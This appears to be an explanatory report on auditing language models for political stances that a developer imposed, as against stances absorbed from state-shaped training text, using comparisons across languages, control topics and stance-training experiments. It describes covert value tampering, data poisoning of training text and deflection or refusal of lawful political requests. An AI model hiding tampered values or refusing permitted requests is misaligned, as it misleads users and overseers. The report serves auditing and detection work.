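# Detecting Imposed Values in Language Models by Comparing Their Answers Across Languages

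## How a language model comes to hold a position on a contested question

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. When people ask them political questions, the answer can depend on the language of the question. *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), a July Associated Press story carried by ABC News, gives an example. Researchers at American universities asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, and it replied that China does not generally count as one. When they asked in Chinese, it replied that "it depends on how you define 'democracy.'"

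Either reply about democracy would be acceptable in a political theory seminar, yet only the language had changed between them. The researchers, who published their study in *Nature* in May 2026, think the difference comes from the model's training text. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for the political science site Good Authority, they argue that a government that controls its country's press also shapes the training text in that country's language, perhaps without meaning to. They have no evidence that any government set out to influence chatbots. Another possible explanation is that someone at OpenAI trained the model to be less critical of Beijing when answering Chinese readers. The two replies fit both explanations, and telling the explanations apart requires some knowledge of how a model comes to hold a position.

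### From training text to finished answer

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model processes an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. At every point it assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the one that actually came next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the sum of these penalties. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true, so if sentences about a certain leader mostly go on to praise him, a model that predicts praise does better than one that does not. Developers still choose which sites to collect and how much of each language to include, but nobody reads more than a small fraction of the collected text. Pretraining produces a base model,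 which continues a text but does not yet reliably answer questions.

Post-training turns the model into an assistant. The developer trains it further on sample answers, and then usually on preferences. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and training makes answers like it more likely. The human raters follow written guidelines, so one line about how to handle Taiwan can change many answers. Their own tastes, which the guidelines don't call for, can also affect which answers they mark. A rule about tone, such as an instruction to avoid giving offence, may shift political answers even if nobody was thinking about politics when writing it.

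A model's answers can still change after its weights are fixed. The operator, which is the company that runs the service and often the model's developer, places standing instructions before every conversation. Users do not normally see these instructions, called the system prompt. The operator can change what the chatbot writes on a subject within minutes by editing one sentence of the prompt, and can reverse the change just as quickly. In 2025 someone at xAI altered the prompt of its chatbot Grok in this way, and the company said the change was unauthorised. Many chatbots also search the web and add what they find to the conversation, so current web pages can influence the answer too.

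The last influence is the filter, a separate program that checks the question or the answer and can block or replace it, regardless of what the model would have written. In November 2026, the online publication AIthropology Lab put questions about feminism in China to nine models, four of them Chinese, in Spanish and in Chinese (*The answers that disappear*, 2026). Twice, text appeared on the screen and then vanished. The natural explanation is a filter that acted after the text had appeared, though a fault in the web page could look much the same to the user.

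### What "imposed" means

A model's *stance* is the position its answers favour on a contested question, measured over many answers. Many are needed because a chatbot usually picks each next word partly at random, according to the model's probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. One English and one Chinese answer about democracy are therefore too few to establish two stances, but a hundred in each language would be enough if the English answers leaned one way and the Chinese answers another.

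An *imposed stance* is one that the developer trained in or enforced on purpose, by its own choice or because a law required it. A *data prior* is a stance that the model picked up from its training text without anyone at the developer choosing it. As a rough guide, data priors come from pretraining and imposed stances come from later stages, but there are exceptions to both. A developer can deliberately remove a viewpoint from the pretraining text, and post-training can tilt a model by accident. The two terms differ in whether someone chose the stance, and an answer alone does not show whether anyone did.

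Government control of the media makes it harder to say whether a model's stance was imposed. *State-shaped data* is training text whose content a government scripted, promoted or censored. Suppose a government closes the critical newspapers and dictates what the others print. Some years later, a developer in California trains a model on web text in that country's language, and its answers favor the government. In ordinary speech, the state imposed that stance, because it forced the text on its newspapers and the text produced the stance. But the officials may never have thought about language models, and the developer never chose the result. Researchers writing in Good Authority describe "the laundering of state-coordinated media" into training data, a process that obscures where a view came from.

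This report counts a position that a model absorbed from its training text as a data prior, however controlled the text was, and calls a position "imposed" only if a developer gave it to the model on purpose. This puts a model that absorbed propaganda in the same class as one that absorbed a country's food preferences, and a reader misled by the propaganda will not care about the distinction between a data prior and an imposed position. But the definition gives the question of whether a position was imposed a definite answer, because it depends only on whether anyone in control of the model chose that position.

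The definition gives uncomfortable results in some cases. A developer may know that state media supply much of its text in some language and keep that text because there is little else to use. The resulting position is still a data prior, although the longer the developer has known, the less it can excuse the position by saying that nobody chose it. A government may also flood the web with articles so that models will learn from them, and the Good Authority researchers expect governments to try this if they are not doing so already. Even though the government acts deliberately, by the definition the developer has imposed nothing.

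*Covert value tampering* means deliberately changing a model's stance while hiding the change from users, overseers or the rest of the developer's staff. An imposed stance need not be covert. A company may publish the guidelines it trains its model on, and a law that requires companies to restrict answers may be public.

### Rules in China and the United States

Chinese law requires providers of generative AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve values, which includes democracy. This requirement is in Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued jointly by seven government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China. The same article prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, undermines national unity or harms "the nation's image". According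 to the law firm White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker China*, the measures are the country's first administrative regulation on generative AI services and took effect on 15 August 2023.

Other articles apply this duty to building and running a model. Article 7 requires training data to come from lawful sources. Article 8 requires clear rules that comply with the Measures for people who label data by hand. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. Article 17 also requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

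The Measures are worded somewhat more narrowly than Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* suggests, which reads them as requiring government approval of every Chinese model before release. Article 2 excludes models not offered to the public in mainland China, and Article 17 covers only services that could sway public opinion, though a general-purpose chatbot would almost certainly qualify.

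Pan and Xu explain that companies police their own products and the regulator polices the companies, which it can fine or shut down. By the regulator's count, 238 generative AI services completed the filing in 2024. Its teams have also audited models directly, looking closely at how they answer politically sensitive questions. From April to July 2025, it ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". It later reported that BaiChuan, a model developer, had dropped questionable data sources and set strict standards for collecting web text, and that 360 and DeepInsight Technology had made their systems more accurate at blocking political and pornographic material. The same mandate thus affected training data at one company and content blocking at two others. If BaiChuan's cleaner data changed how its next model answered political questions, the model would have an imposed stance that looked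 exactly like a data prior.

Ozerov wrote in October 2026, in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a piece for the testing company Vals AI, that companies in China are still subject to content regulations, some of them on political topics. These rules give Chinese developers an ongoing reason to impose a stance on their models. But a particular answer may instead come from the training data, which includes text from a press and an internet that the state has censored for decades. Pan and Xu reserve "censorship" for restrictions that companies carry out under legal compulsion, and they treat the state's influence through training text as a separate, indirect route.

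The American rule covers what federal agencies buy, not what companies sell to anyone else. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty openly. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools, and developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs" unless the user prompted the judgment or can readily find it.

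The word "intentionally" matters for an audit because it means that a data prior, however lopsided, does not breach the clause about developers. An agency would have to argue from the rest of the neutrality principle or from truth-seeking. The exception for judgments that users can readily find also matters, because it makes the prohibition close to a ban on hidden imposition and leaves room for declared imposition. The order itself takes a position by calling "diversity, equity, and inclusion" a destructive ideology, and a developer that retrained a model to satisfy a federal buyer on that point would also be imposing a stance in the sense defined above.

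On 11 December 2025, Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued instructions for carrying out the order. His memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), told agencies to write the principles into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, into existing contracts before extending them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. National security systems are exempt, although the memo encourages agencies to follow it there too. The memo lapses after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise.

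The memo is in force for now, and the bureaucracy is still adopting it. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on 20 October 2026 the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent out templates for tenders and contracts and called compliance mandatory. Hickok (2026) had objected in Lawfare in March that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and barely affects existing contracts.

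### What an auditor can see

Most people who audit commercial models can only ask questions and read the answers. With thousands of questions in several languages, they can estimate a stance quite precisely. But pretraining, post-training, the system prompt and filters jointly produce every answer, and a refusal to discuss a president might come from any of them. The company can also replace the model or edit the prompt during the audit. Access through a programming interface helps a little because the auditor then writes the system prompt, though the company may still run its own filters. The Good Authority researchers name this opacity as a main obstacle. None of their studies could settle the cause alone, and they rest their case on several together.

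Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model privately, without the operator's prompt or external filters. Any stance that remains is in the weights. An auditor can read the exact probability that the model gives to "is" or "is not" after "China", while an outsider has to estimate it by counting replies. If the developer has also released the base model, the auditor can compare the model before and after post-training. The auditor can also train a copy further on selected text and see how its answers change. However, the weights are the sum of countless small adjustments, and they contain no record of which document or instruction caused each one.

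An auditor who wants to know how a model came to hold a position needs its training records: the lists of text sources, the guidelines for the people who marked answers, the pairs they marked, the successive system prompts, and ideally the messages in which staff discussed all this. These records would show any decision to give the model that position. Outsiders seldom get them, and the law gives access mainly to governments. Article 19 of China's Interim Measures requires providers to explain their training data sources, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work to inspectors, who must keep commercial secrets confidential. The regulator that restricts a Chinese model's answers is therefore likely to be its best-informed auditor.

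American agencies get less information. Vought's memo requires vendors to supply a usage policy, summary documents about the model, user guides and a channel for complaints. An agency that wants more may ask about training, system prompts, filters, tests with paired political prompts, and any changes made to comply with a foreign government's regulations. The memo adds that comparisons across languages will sometimes be necessary. An honest answer about foreign regulations would identify an imposed stance without any testing, but the agency has to trust the vendor's answer because the memo discourages buyers from demanding the weights. Even full records would not settle the question, because someone who secretly tampers with a model has good reason to keep the change out of them. The auditor would then have to rely on the model's answers and, if they are available, its weights.

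## What each cause predicts when the language changes

An auditor who has only a model's answers must infer the cause from them. The auditor lists the possible causes, works out what pattern of answers each would produce on its own, and compares these patterns with the model's actual answers. If two causes would produce the same pattern, asking more questions of the same kind will not distinguish them.

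Changing the language helps because pretraining does not force a model to hold the same position in every language. The model predicts best by continuing Chinese text as Chinese writers would and English text as English writers would. According to *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), a prompt in Chinese probably gives Chinese-language training text more influence on the answer. But the same weights produce every answer, and what a model learns in one language often affects its answers in others. Much of the dispute about language comparisons is over the size of this effect.

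### What the auditor compares

The *language gap* is the difference between one model's stances on the same questions in two languages. The *origin gap* is the difference in stance between models from different countries or developers when the auditor questions them in the same language. A *referent swap* changes only the country, leader or group named in a request. For example, it turns a request for help with a petition in Beijing into one for help with the same petition in Washington. *Control topics* are subjects, such as football or the weather, on which the auditor has no reason to expect the stance being tested.

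The auditor also has to record the form of each answer, because a model can refuse, give slanted content, or *deflect*, which means avoiding the question without openly refusing it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, scored refusal and slant separately in 21,708 answers from nine models that accept both images and text. When the researchers switched their prompts from English to Chinese, the share of answers that advanced the Chinese government's account of the subject rose from 5.85 to 15.98 percent, while refusals fell from 4.87 to 3.38 percent. An audit that counted only refusals would have found the models slightly more open in Chinese. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found that the Chinese-developed models they tested deflected about 2 percent of political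 requests in English and 23 percent in Chinese.

### Five possible causes

Suppose the Chinese-language web praises China's leaders, the English-language web does not, and the developer did nothing about either. The model then has a data prior specific to one language, and its Chinese answers about those leaders should be warmer than its English ones. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in commercial chatbots in their *Nature* study, *State media control influences large language models*. Models from different countries should show a similar gap, provided their developers collected similar text. Asking about Canada's prime minister instead of Xi Jinping should remove most of the warmth.

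A data prior of this kind should appear mainly as slanted content rather than refusals, because web pages rarely contain refusals to discuss a subject. But censorship also removes text, and a model trained on almost nothing about a protest may answer vaguely or wrongly. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which even Western models avoided topics forbidden in China when prompted in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, but not in Traditional Chinese. So a model may avoid a subject without any mandate to do so.

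A data prior can also be common to all languages. Many models train mostly on English text, so an assumption common among English writers may influence the answers in Finnish, or writers in every language may share the assumption. The auditor should then find a stance but no language gap, and little origin gap among developers who use similar text. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites one count in which 96.3 percent of models land in the libertarian-left quadrant of the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire. Shared text would explain this agreement, but so would similar post-training at every company.

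*Preference training*, in which raters mark the better of two answers, may use mostly English pairs. If the model applies what it learns from them in every language, the resulting stance will be about equally strong in all of them. If the effect weakens in languages distant from English, the stance will be strongest in English. The origin gap can be large either way, since each developer writes its own guidelines. A referent swap should matter only if the pairs dealt with particular countries. The model will learn to refuse if raters preferred polite refusals, and to slant its answers if they preferred one side's arguments. Pan and Xu note that the social context that shapes a country's training text can also affect the human feedback used in post-training, so the stance need not be deliberate.

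A *mandate* here is an instruction, from a law or from the company's management, about how to treat certain topics. A developer may apply it in only one language, by training on examples in that language or by adding a line to the system prompt for users who write in it. The stance should then be strong in that language and weak or absent in others. The origin gap should appear in the same language, because competitors without the mandate have no reason to train their models to take the stance. A referent swap that replaces the protected country with another should remove the effect.

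Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, describes a model that fits this pattern. GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 English questions on subjects sensitive in China accurately and in detail. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong, although its English answers showed that it had the facts. But Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, also answered every question in English and refused roughly a fifth of them in Chinese, and Microsoft had no obvious mandate to enforce. Frank thinks provocative wording, not the topic, triggered Phi-4's refusals.

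*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* reports a finding by Urman and Makhortykh (2025) that Google's former chatbot Bard refused 90 percent of queries about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 percent in English. Russian web pages discuss Putin constantly, so a data prior probably doesn't explain so many refusals. They more plausibly come from something Google trained in or enforced, though the numbers don't show whether anyone there chose to treat Russian differently, or why.

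The remaining cause is a filter on outputs. It produces a language gap if it covers some languages better than others, for instance because its word list is in Chinese. The origin gap depends on who operates the model, since the same weights run on the auditor's own machine would not show the behaviour. A referent swap should have an abrupt effect because a listed name is either in the text or not. Filters can also block harmless questions. When Pan and Xu asked the Chinese model DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suggest the reason may be nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. Either an overbroad filter or overbroad training could explain the refusal.

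The wording of a refusal gives some evidence of its cause. Noels and colleagues attribute error messages and identical stock refusals to a rule outside the model, and refusals in varied wording to the model's own post-training. This is an assumption, and the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 does not fit it well. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before answering. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that on sensitive questions R1 skipped this step and produced template-like praise of China or, much less often, a stock refusal. Privately run copies did the same, so the stock text came from the weights.

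The table sets out what an auditor should expect if each cause acted alone.

| Cause | Language gap | Origin gap, same language | Referent swap | Control topics | Refusal or slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data prior in one language | Yes, towards that language's text | Small if developers use similar text | Stance weakens away from the favoured country, mainly in that language | Little or no gap | Mostly slant; vagueness where censorship left little text |
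| Data prior in all languages | Little or none | Small if developers use similar text | Same change in every language | Little or no gap | Mostly slant |
| Preference training mainly in English | Small if the training carries over; otherwise strongest in English | Large if developers preferred different answers | Matters only if the training concerned particular countries | Little gap, unless the training changed general tone | Either |
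| Mandate for one language | Yes, strongest in that language | Large in that language, small elsewhere | Large effect for the protected country | Little or no gap | Either, including deflection |
| Filter on outputs | Depends on the languages the filter covers | Follows the operator, not the weights | Abrupt, tied to listed names | Occasional accidental blocks | Refusals, errors, vanishing text |

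A data prior in one language and a mandate for one language share most of their predictions. Both produce a gap on sensitive topics, leave controls mostly unchanged, and vary with the country named. A language gap is therefore not sufficient evidence that anyone imposed a stance. A developer can also impose a stance without producing a gap, by training it in through English examples that carry over to other languages or by training it in every language. The answers would then look like those from a data prior common to all languages.

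The origin gap should separate the data prior from the mandate only if developers train on similar text. A Chinese company may well use more Chinese text than an American one, and its model could then favour Beijing more without a mandate. Referent swaps have a similar weakness. When Liu and colleagues asked in English for help with lawful political activity, American models refused 22.9 percent of requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. Chinese models refused 86.1 percent and 24.0 percent respectively, a much larger difference. The American result may reflect what the training text contains about the risks of organising in China, so a model could respond differently to the country named without a mandate from Beijing. Liu and colleagues say their design cannot separate the effects of training text from those of post-training or company policy.

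### Two opposed readings of a language gap

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from gaps between a model's answers in different languages. On one reading, a gap shows that a mandate to restrict answers was not applied in every language. A company under such a mandate would start with the language of its users and its regulator. It would test the model and collect examples in that language, and put less effort into languages that inspectors are unlikely to try. In languages with little of this training, the model would still give its unrestricted answers.

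The strongest numbers for this reading come from R1. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and three other models did not treat as unsafe, then had a language model translate them. R1 censored 99.6 percent of the prompts in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. The researchers suggest that these rates may reflect how much emphasis each language received in training. The English rate is 100 percent because of how they selected the prompts, so we cannot tell from these figures whether R1 is stricter in Chinese than in English. The fall from Chinese to Farsi is more informative, though translation may account for part of it if some sensitive names lost their usual form in Farsi. Farsi web text seems unlikely to have taught a model to skip its reasoning and recite a template, so deliberate training is the likelier source of the censorship.

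The opposite reading is that a gap between languages points to training data, because deliberate training affects languages evenly while training text differs by language. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) found that English-only preference training moved two models almost uniformly across five Western languages. If a mandate spreads in the same way, it cannot explain why Chinese answers differ from English ones. Pan and Xu similarly argue that training text should produce more censorship in Chinese. The gaps they found between languages were much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models, so they conclude that text alone does not explain why Chinese and foreign models differ.

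Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows a stance from post-training at full strength even in English. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked models which of two countries had acted more justifiably and measured the preference for China in log-odds, where zero is neutral and +3 means odds of roughly 20 to 1. Qwen 2.5 scored +2.91 in English and +1.92 in Chinese. Its base model, which had not been post-trained, was close to neutral in English. An auditor who expected the Chinese answers to favour China more would have found the opposite, perhaps because the English score was already so high that a Chinese prompt could not raise it.

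In the same study, by contrast, the chat model from the French company Mistral favoured France in French (+0.45) and disfavoured it in English (−1.46). If post-training caused this, its effect did not spread evenly across the two languages. But in English, Mistral gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.09, so its English score is a poor guide to what it would normally write. Bladon and Bent warn that the result depends on that score.

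The readings differ on how fully a trained stance carries over between languages, and the answer probably varies from case to case. German, Spanish and English are closely related and share much of their vocabulary, and Weeber and colleagues caution that Chinese or Arabic may behave differently. The R1 figures support part of each reading. Censorship weakened in Farsi, as the incomplete-mandate reading requires. But R1 still censored 61 percent of the prompts there, although DeepSeek had little reason to train it in that language, so most of the behaviour seems to have carried over.

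Under both readings, an auditor would expect a Chinese model to be closest to Beijing's position when it answers in Chinese. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) found the reverse on the sovereignty of Taiwan. Of 17 models, 15 gave measurably different positions in Chinese and English, and three from Chinese developers scored lower in English: DeepSeek scored 5 out of 10 in Chinese and 1 in English, Qwen scored 3 and 2, and Kimi scored 2 and 1. The Qwen and Kimi differences are only one point each, but the DeepSeek result is harder to dismiss. Ko's possible causes range from the make-up of the training data to deliberate propaganda aimed at foreigners. Taiwan's press also writes in Chinese, which may make Chinese text on this subject less one-sided than Chinese text about Xi Jinping.

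A gap also does not show which answer somebody changed. Suppose a model absorbs a favourable view of a government in both languages, and its developer then trains it, in English, to be more critical. If that training does not carry over to Chinese, the audit will find that the Chinese answers are more favourable than the English ones. It would find the same gap if someone had imposed the favourable view in Chinese, but in this case the imposed stance is the English one.

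### Subtracting the gap on control topics

Some language gaps have nothing to do with politics. A model may simply write more warmly in one language, or the person or program scoring the answers may be more lenient there. Control topics allow the auditor to estimate such general effects and subtract them. Let *T*₁ and *T*₂ be a model's average scores on the target topics in two languages, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ its average scores on the controls. The measure is

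*D* = (*T*₁ − *T*₂) − (*C*₁ − *C*₂).

Economists call this a difference in differences. In an invented example, scores run from −1 (hostile to a government) to +1 (favourable to it). On the target topics, the model scores 0.6 in Chinese and 0.1 in English, a gap of 0.5. On the controls, which ask about other governments, it scores 0.2 and 0.1, a gap of 0.1. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives *D* = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. About a fifth of the original gap arose because the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to governments in general.

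The subtraction assumes that, without any special cause, the target topics would have shifted between languages as much as the controls did. The controls therefore have to resemble the targets in everything except the stance. Frank paired each English question about China with one about a Western event, such as the 1970 Kent State shootings for Tiananmen, and the models answered the Western questions neutrally. But the 16 Chinese-language questions were all about China and all used accusatory or provocative wording. Without Chinese-language controls, the study cannot show whether Phi-4 would also refuse a provocative Chinese question about Kent State.

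Auditors can apply the same subtraction to the origin gap. Yang and colleagues compared politically sensitive images with harmless ones, such as the standard portrait of Mao. Chinese models gave the government's account in 18.38 percent of answers about the sensitive images and 3.54 percent of answers about the harmless ones. For foreign models, the figures were 5.92 and 0.37 percent. The origin gap was thus 9.28 points larger on the sensitive images. When a second language model scored the same answers, the difference was 4.70 points, too small to rule out chance.

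A state that scripts its newspapers has reason to control news about leaders, protests and disputed territory, but little reason to control the football results. Training text shaped by such a state is therefore slanted on much the same topics that a mandate would protect. This weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that a gap so concentrated on sensitive subjects is hard to explain by the make-up of the training text alone. A positive *D* is evidence against general warmth, poor translation and lenient scoring, but it fits a data prior as well as it fits an imposed stance.

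The result can also depend on whether the auditor compares differences or ratios. In the same study, switching from English to Chinese raised the share of answers giving the government's account from 7.1 to 18.7 percent in Chinese models and from 1.6 to 6.4 percent in foreign ones. The increase in percentage points was more than twice as large in the Chinese models, but the proportional increase was larger in the foreign models, at fourfold compared with about 2.6 times. Yang and colleagues prefer a regression in odds, which shows roughly the same language effect in both groups. That favours a shared cause for the language gap, such as shared Chinese text, but the higher level in Chinese models still needs a separate explanation.

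Published studies often report *D* as the interaction term of a regression, which is the same quantity with a margin of error. Liu and colleagues estimated one for refusals and found that the gap between four Chinese and four American models was 18.4 points larger on political requests than on other harmful requests of similar severity. About a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four gave a difference at least as large, and the estimate fell to −0.9 when two of the American models were left out. Collecting thousands of answers from each model does little to reduce this uncertainty, because the comparison includes only eight models.

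### How far a gap should change an auditor's mind

A gap that fits several causes can still make some of them more likely than others. The likelihood ratio measures how much by dividing the probability of the gap under one cause by its probability under another. Multiplying the prior odds of the two causes by this ratio gives the new odds.

The following numbers are invented and apply only when the auditor has already established that the model has a stance in at least one language. Suppose a gap between languages appears in 80 percent of cases where the stance is a data prior and in 30 percent of cases where someone imposed it, and the auditor starts with even odds of imposition. If the auditor sees a gap, the odds become 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 to 1, or a probability of about 27 percent. If there is no gap, the odds become 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5 to 1, or a probability of about 78 percent.

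The lack of a gap between languages is evidence of imposition only when the answers lean the same way in both. A model with no position on Taiwan will also show no gap, and that is no reason to think somebody tampered with it.

The two rates assume that a gap between languages points to training data as the cause. An auditor who thinks that mandates usually miss some languages could swap the rates, and a gap would then raise the probability of imposition from 50 to 73 percent instead of lowering it to 27. If both rates were 80 percent, a gap would not be evidence either way. The rates can also change over time. Waight and colleagues point out that companies could remove language differences by translating questions behind the scenes or by extensive fine-tuning, without removing the influence of state media. As more companies did so, data priors would produce fewer gaps, and the absence of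 a gap would become weaker evidence of imposition.

The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. If a developer has a legal duty to restrict political answers, an auditor might reasonably start with an 80 percent probability of imposition. With the original rates, a gap would lower this to 60 percent and no gap would raise it to 93 percent, so imposition would remain the more likely explanation either way.

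Gaps between English and several other languages are not independent evidence, because every comparison uses the same English answers and the same weights. If an auditor found gaps with ten languages, a single correction in English could have caused all of them, so the ten gaps may be worth little more than one. An auditor who ignored this and applied the ratio of 0.375 ten times would get odds of about 18,000 to 1 against imposition. Replacing the invented rates with real ones would require models whose history the researchers know, ideally because they trained the stance into the models themselves.

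## Experiments that train a position in and test it in several languages

Two teams have trained a stance into language models and then measured it in several languages. Weeber and colleagues used English preference training, which shifted answers about equally in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Waight and colleagues trained a model on Chinese news, and its answers shifted most in Chinese. These results are consistent with the view that a gap between languages is a sign that a stance came from training text. But the experiments differed in more than the kind of training, and those other differences could also explain the results.

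### Preference training on English manifestos

A model that gives the same political answers in English and German may have one opinion that it uses in both languages, or two separate opinions that happen to agree. Asking it more questions will not show which is true. Weeber and colleagues therefore changed the models' opinions using English text only. If the German answers changed in the same way as the English ones, the two languages had to share something inside the model.

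They started with 15 models that could already follow instructions and 239 statements from European voting advice applications, which are websites that match voters with parties. The models had to agree or disagree with each statement in each of the five languages. Answers to such questions often change with the wording, so the researchers wrote 72 versions of every statement, including paraphrases, negations and reversed answer options. They sampled 30 answers to each version, for a total of 516,240 answers per model in each language. Only six models passed at least half of the consistency checks on average.

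Before any further training, language made no significant difference to these six models' overall left–right position. There were a few differences on single issues; for example, the German, Spanish and Italian answers favoured environmental protection more than the English ones. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports larger differences between English, Spanish and French, but it used only four answers per question for each model and language, so chance could have affected its results more.

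Weeber and colleagues then took two of the six, Microsoft's Phi3.5-3B and Meta's Llama3.1-8B, and trained them with direct preference optimization (DPO). Each DPO example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Training begins with two identical copies of the model. One, the reference, stays fixed, and training adjusts the other. For each example, the program works out how much more probable the preferred answer has become in the adjusted copy than in the reference, does the same for the rejected answer, and subtracts:

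*m* = log [*p*(preferred) / *p*₀(preferred)] − log [*p*(rejected) / *p*₀(rejected)]

Here *p* is the probability in the adjusted copy and *p*₀ the probability in the reference. The margin *m* is zero at the start and grows as the copy shifts towards the preferred answer. The penalty is −log σ(β*m*), where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and β is a constant the developer sets. Training changes the weights to make this penalty smaller.

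Suppose the reference gives "agree" and "disagree" a probability of 0.5 each, "agree" is the preferred answer, and β is 0.1. The penalty starts at 0.69. If training moves the copy to 0.8 and 0.2, *m* rises to 1.39 and the penalty falls to 0.63. A larger β makes the penalty flatten sooner, which keeps the copy closer to the reference. The formula has no term for language. When every example is in English, the German answers can change only because some of the adjusted weights also help to produce German.

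The examples came from party manifestos written in English in seven countries, among them the United States, South Africa and Ireland. The researchers drew 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning sentences and put each in two questions, one for each order of the answer options, which made 20,000 examples. In the left-wing dataset, the preferred answer was to agree with left-leaning sentences, such as one calling for market regulation, and to disagree with right-leaning ones. The right-wing dataset was built the same way, with the preferences reversed. Because "agree" was the preferred answer half the time, a model could not reduce its penalty by agreeing with everything.

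Both models moved in the intended direction on most issues. They moved further under right-wing training because they had started out on the left. Their answers shifted similarly in all five languages. After training, Phi3.5's answers did not differ significantly between languages on any issue. Llama 3.1's differed significantly only on expanding the welfare state, and only after right-wing training. The shift was weaker when the researchers used a cruder left–right index to pick the training sentences.

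The test found no significant difference, but it could have missed a modest gap on any one of the eight policy issues, because each rests on only 16 to 55 statements. Training also made the answers less usable outside English. The share of answers that clearly agreed or disagreed fell from 98.1 to 86.5 percent in French and from 99.4 to 96.3 percent in English. This comparison is rough because the earlier figures cover all six robust models and the later ones cover only the trained versions. Weeber and colleagues suggest that the models may have begun to reply in English more often. The scoring excluded such replies, so the French result covers only the remaining answers.

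The training examples used the same question templates as the test, so the models might have learned only how to fill in a questionnaire. To check this, the researchers asked them for short opinionated texts on subjects such as privatization and police powers, and had a larger Llama model rate the texts. Those from the left-trained models leaned furthest left and those from the right-trained models least, although almost all still leaned left. The training therefore changed the stance of the models' ordinary writing too, but it is less certain whether it did so equally in all five languages, because the researchers averaged these ratings by model.

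### Continued pretraining on Chinese news

Waight and colleagues trained models on text instead of preferences. They used continued pretraining, which resumes next-word prediction on new documents. They started with Llama 2 13b, an older Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and made three versions. They trained the first on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. They trained the second on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. They trained the third on general Chinese web text, after removing anything that closely resembled state-coordinated media.

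Each version received 64,000 examples, and the researchers saved a copy after every 6,400. To enable the models to answer questions, the researchers gave every copy and the original model the same brief post-training on 6,706 general instructions, nearly all in English. They then asked the models 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. For each question, GPT-4o judged whether the retrained model's answer or the original model's was more favourable to China. The *win rate* is the share of questions on which it chose the retrained model's answer, so 50 percent means no change.

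In Chinese, the version trained on scripted news reached a win rate of almost 80 percent after the first 6,400 examples. The other two kinds of text also raised the rate, but by less. All three versions were trained on Chinese text, so the language alone cannot explain why the scripted articles had a larger effect.

A win rate measures how often answers became more favourable but not by how much, which the answers themselves help show. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web text both answered that it is an autocratic country. The version trained on unscripted news denied it and described a hybrid system. The version trained on scripted news also denied it and added that "China is a democratic country". This order did not hold for every question. When asked whether local elections are fair, the web-text version called them fair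 and described China as having a multi-party system, while the version trained on unscripted news mentioned unfair rules and government influence.

Scripted articles may work better because they repeat the same sentences. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts in models by training them on invented documents. Whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the false fact directly mattered much more than whether they looked realistic or came from a credible source. Government scripts are also direct, and they are consistent because many newspapers print the same sentences. But the scripted articles may also just contain more praise. The matching used broad topics such as local politics, and articles on the same topic can differ greatly in tone.

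The researchers asked the scripted-news version the China questions in eight languages. Outside simplified Chinese, the script of the training text, the effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, then Korean, and weaker in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. English answers also shifted, but less than Chinese ones. Waight and colleagues attribute these differences to shared *tokens*, the characters and pieces of words into which a model divides text. Traditional Chinese and Japanese share many characters with simplified Chinese. Vietnamese borrowed much of its vocabulary from Chinese but uses the Latin alphabet, so it shares few tokens with Chinese.

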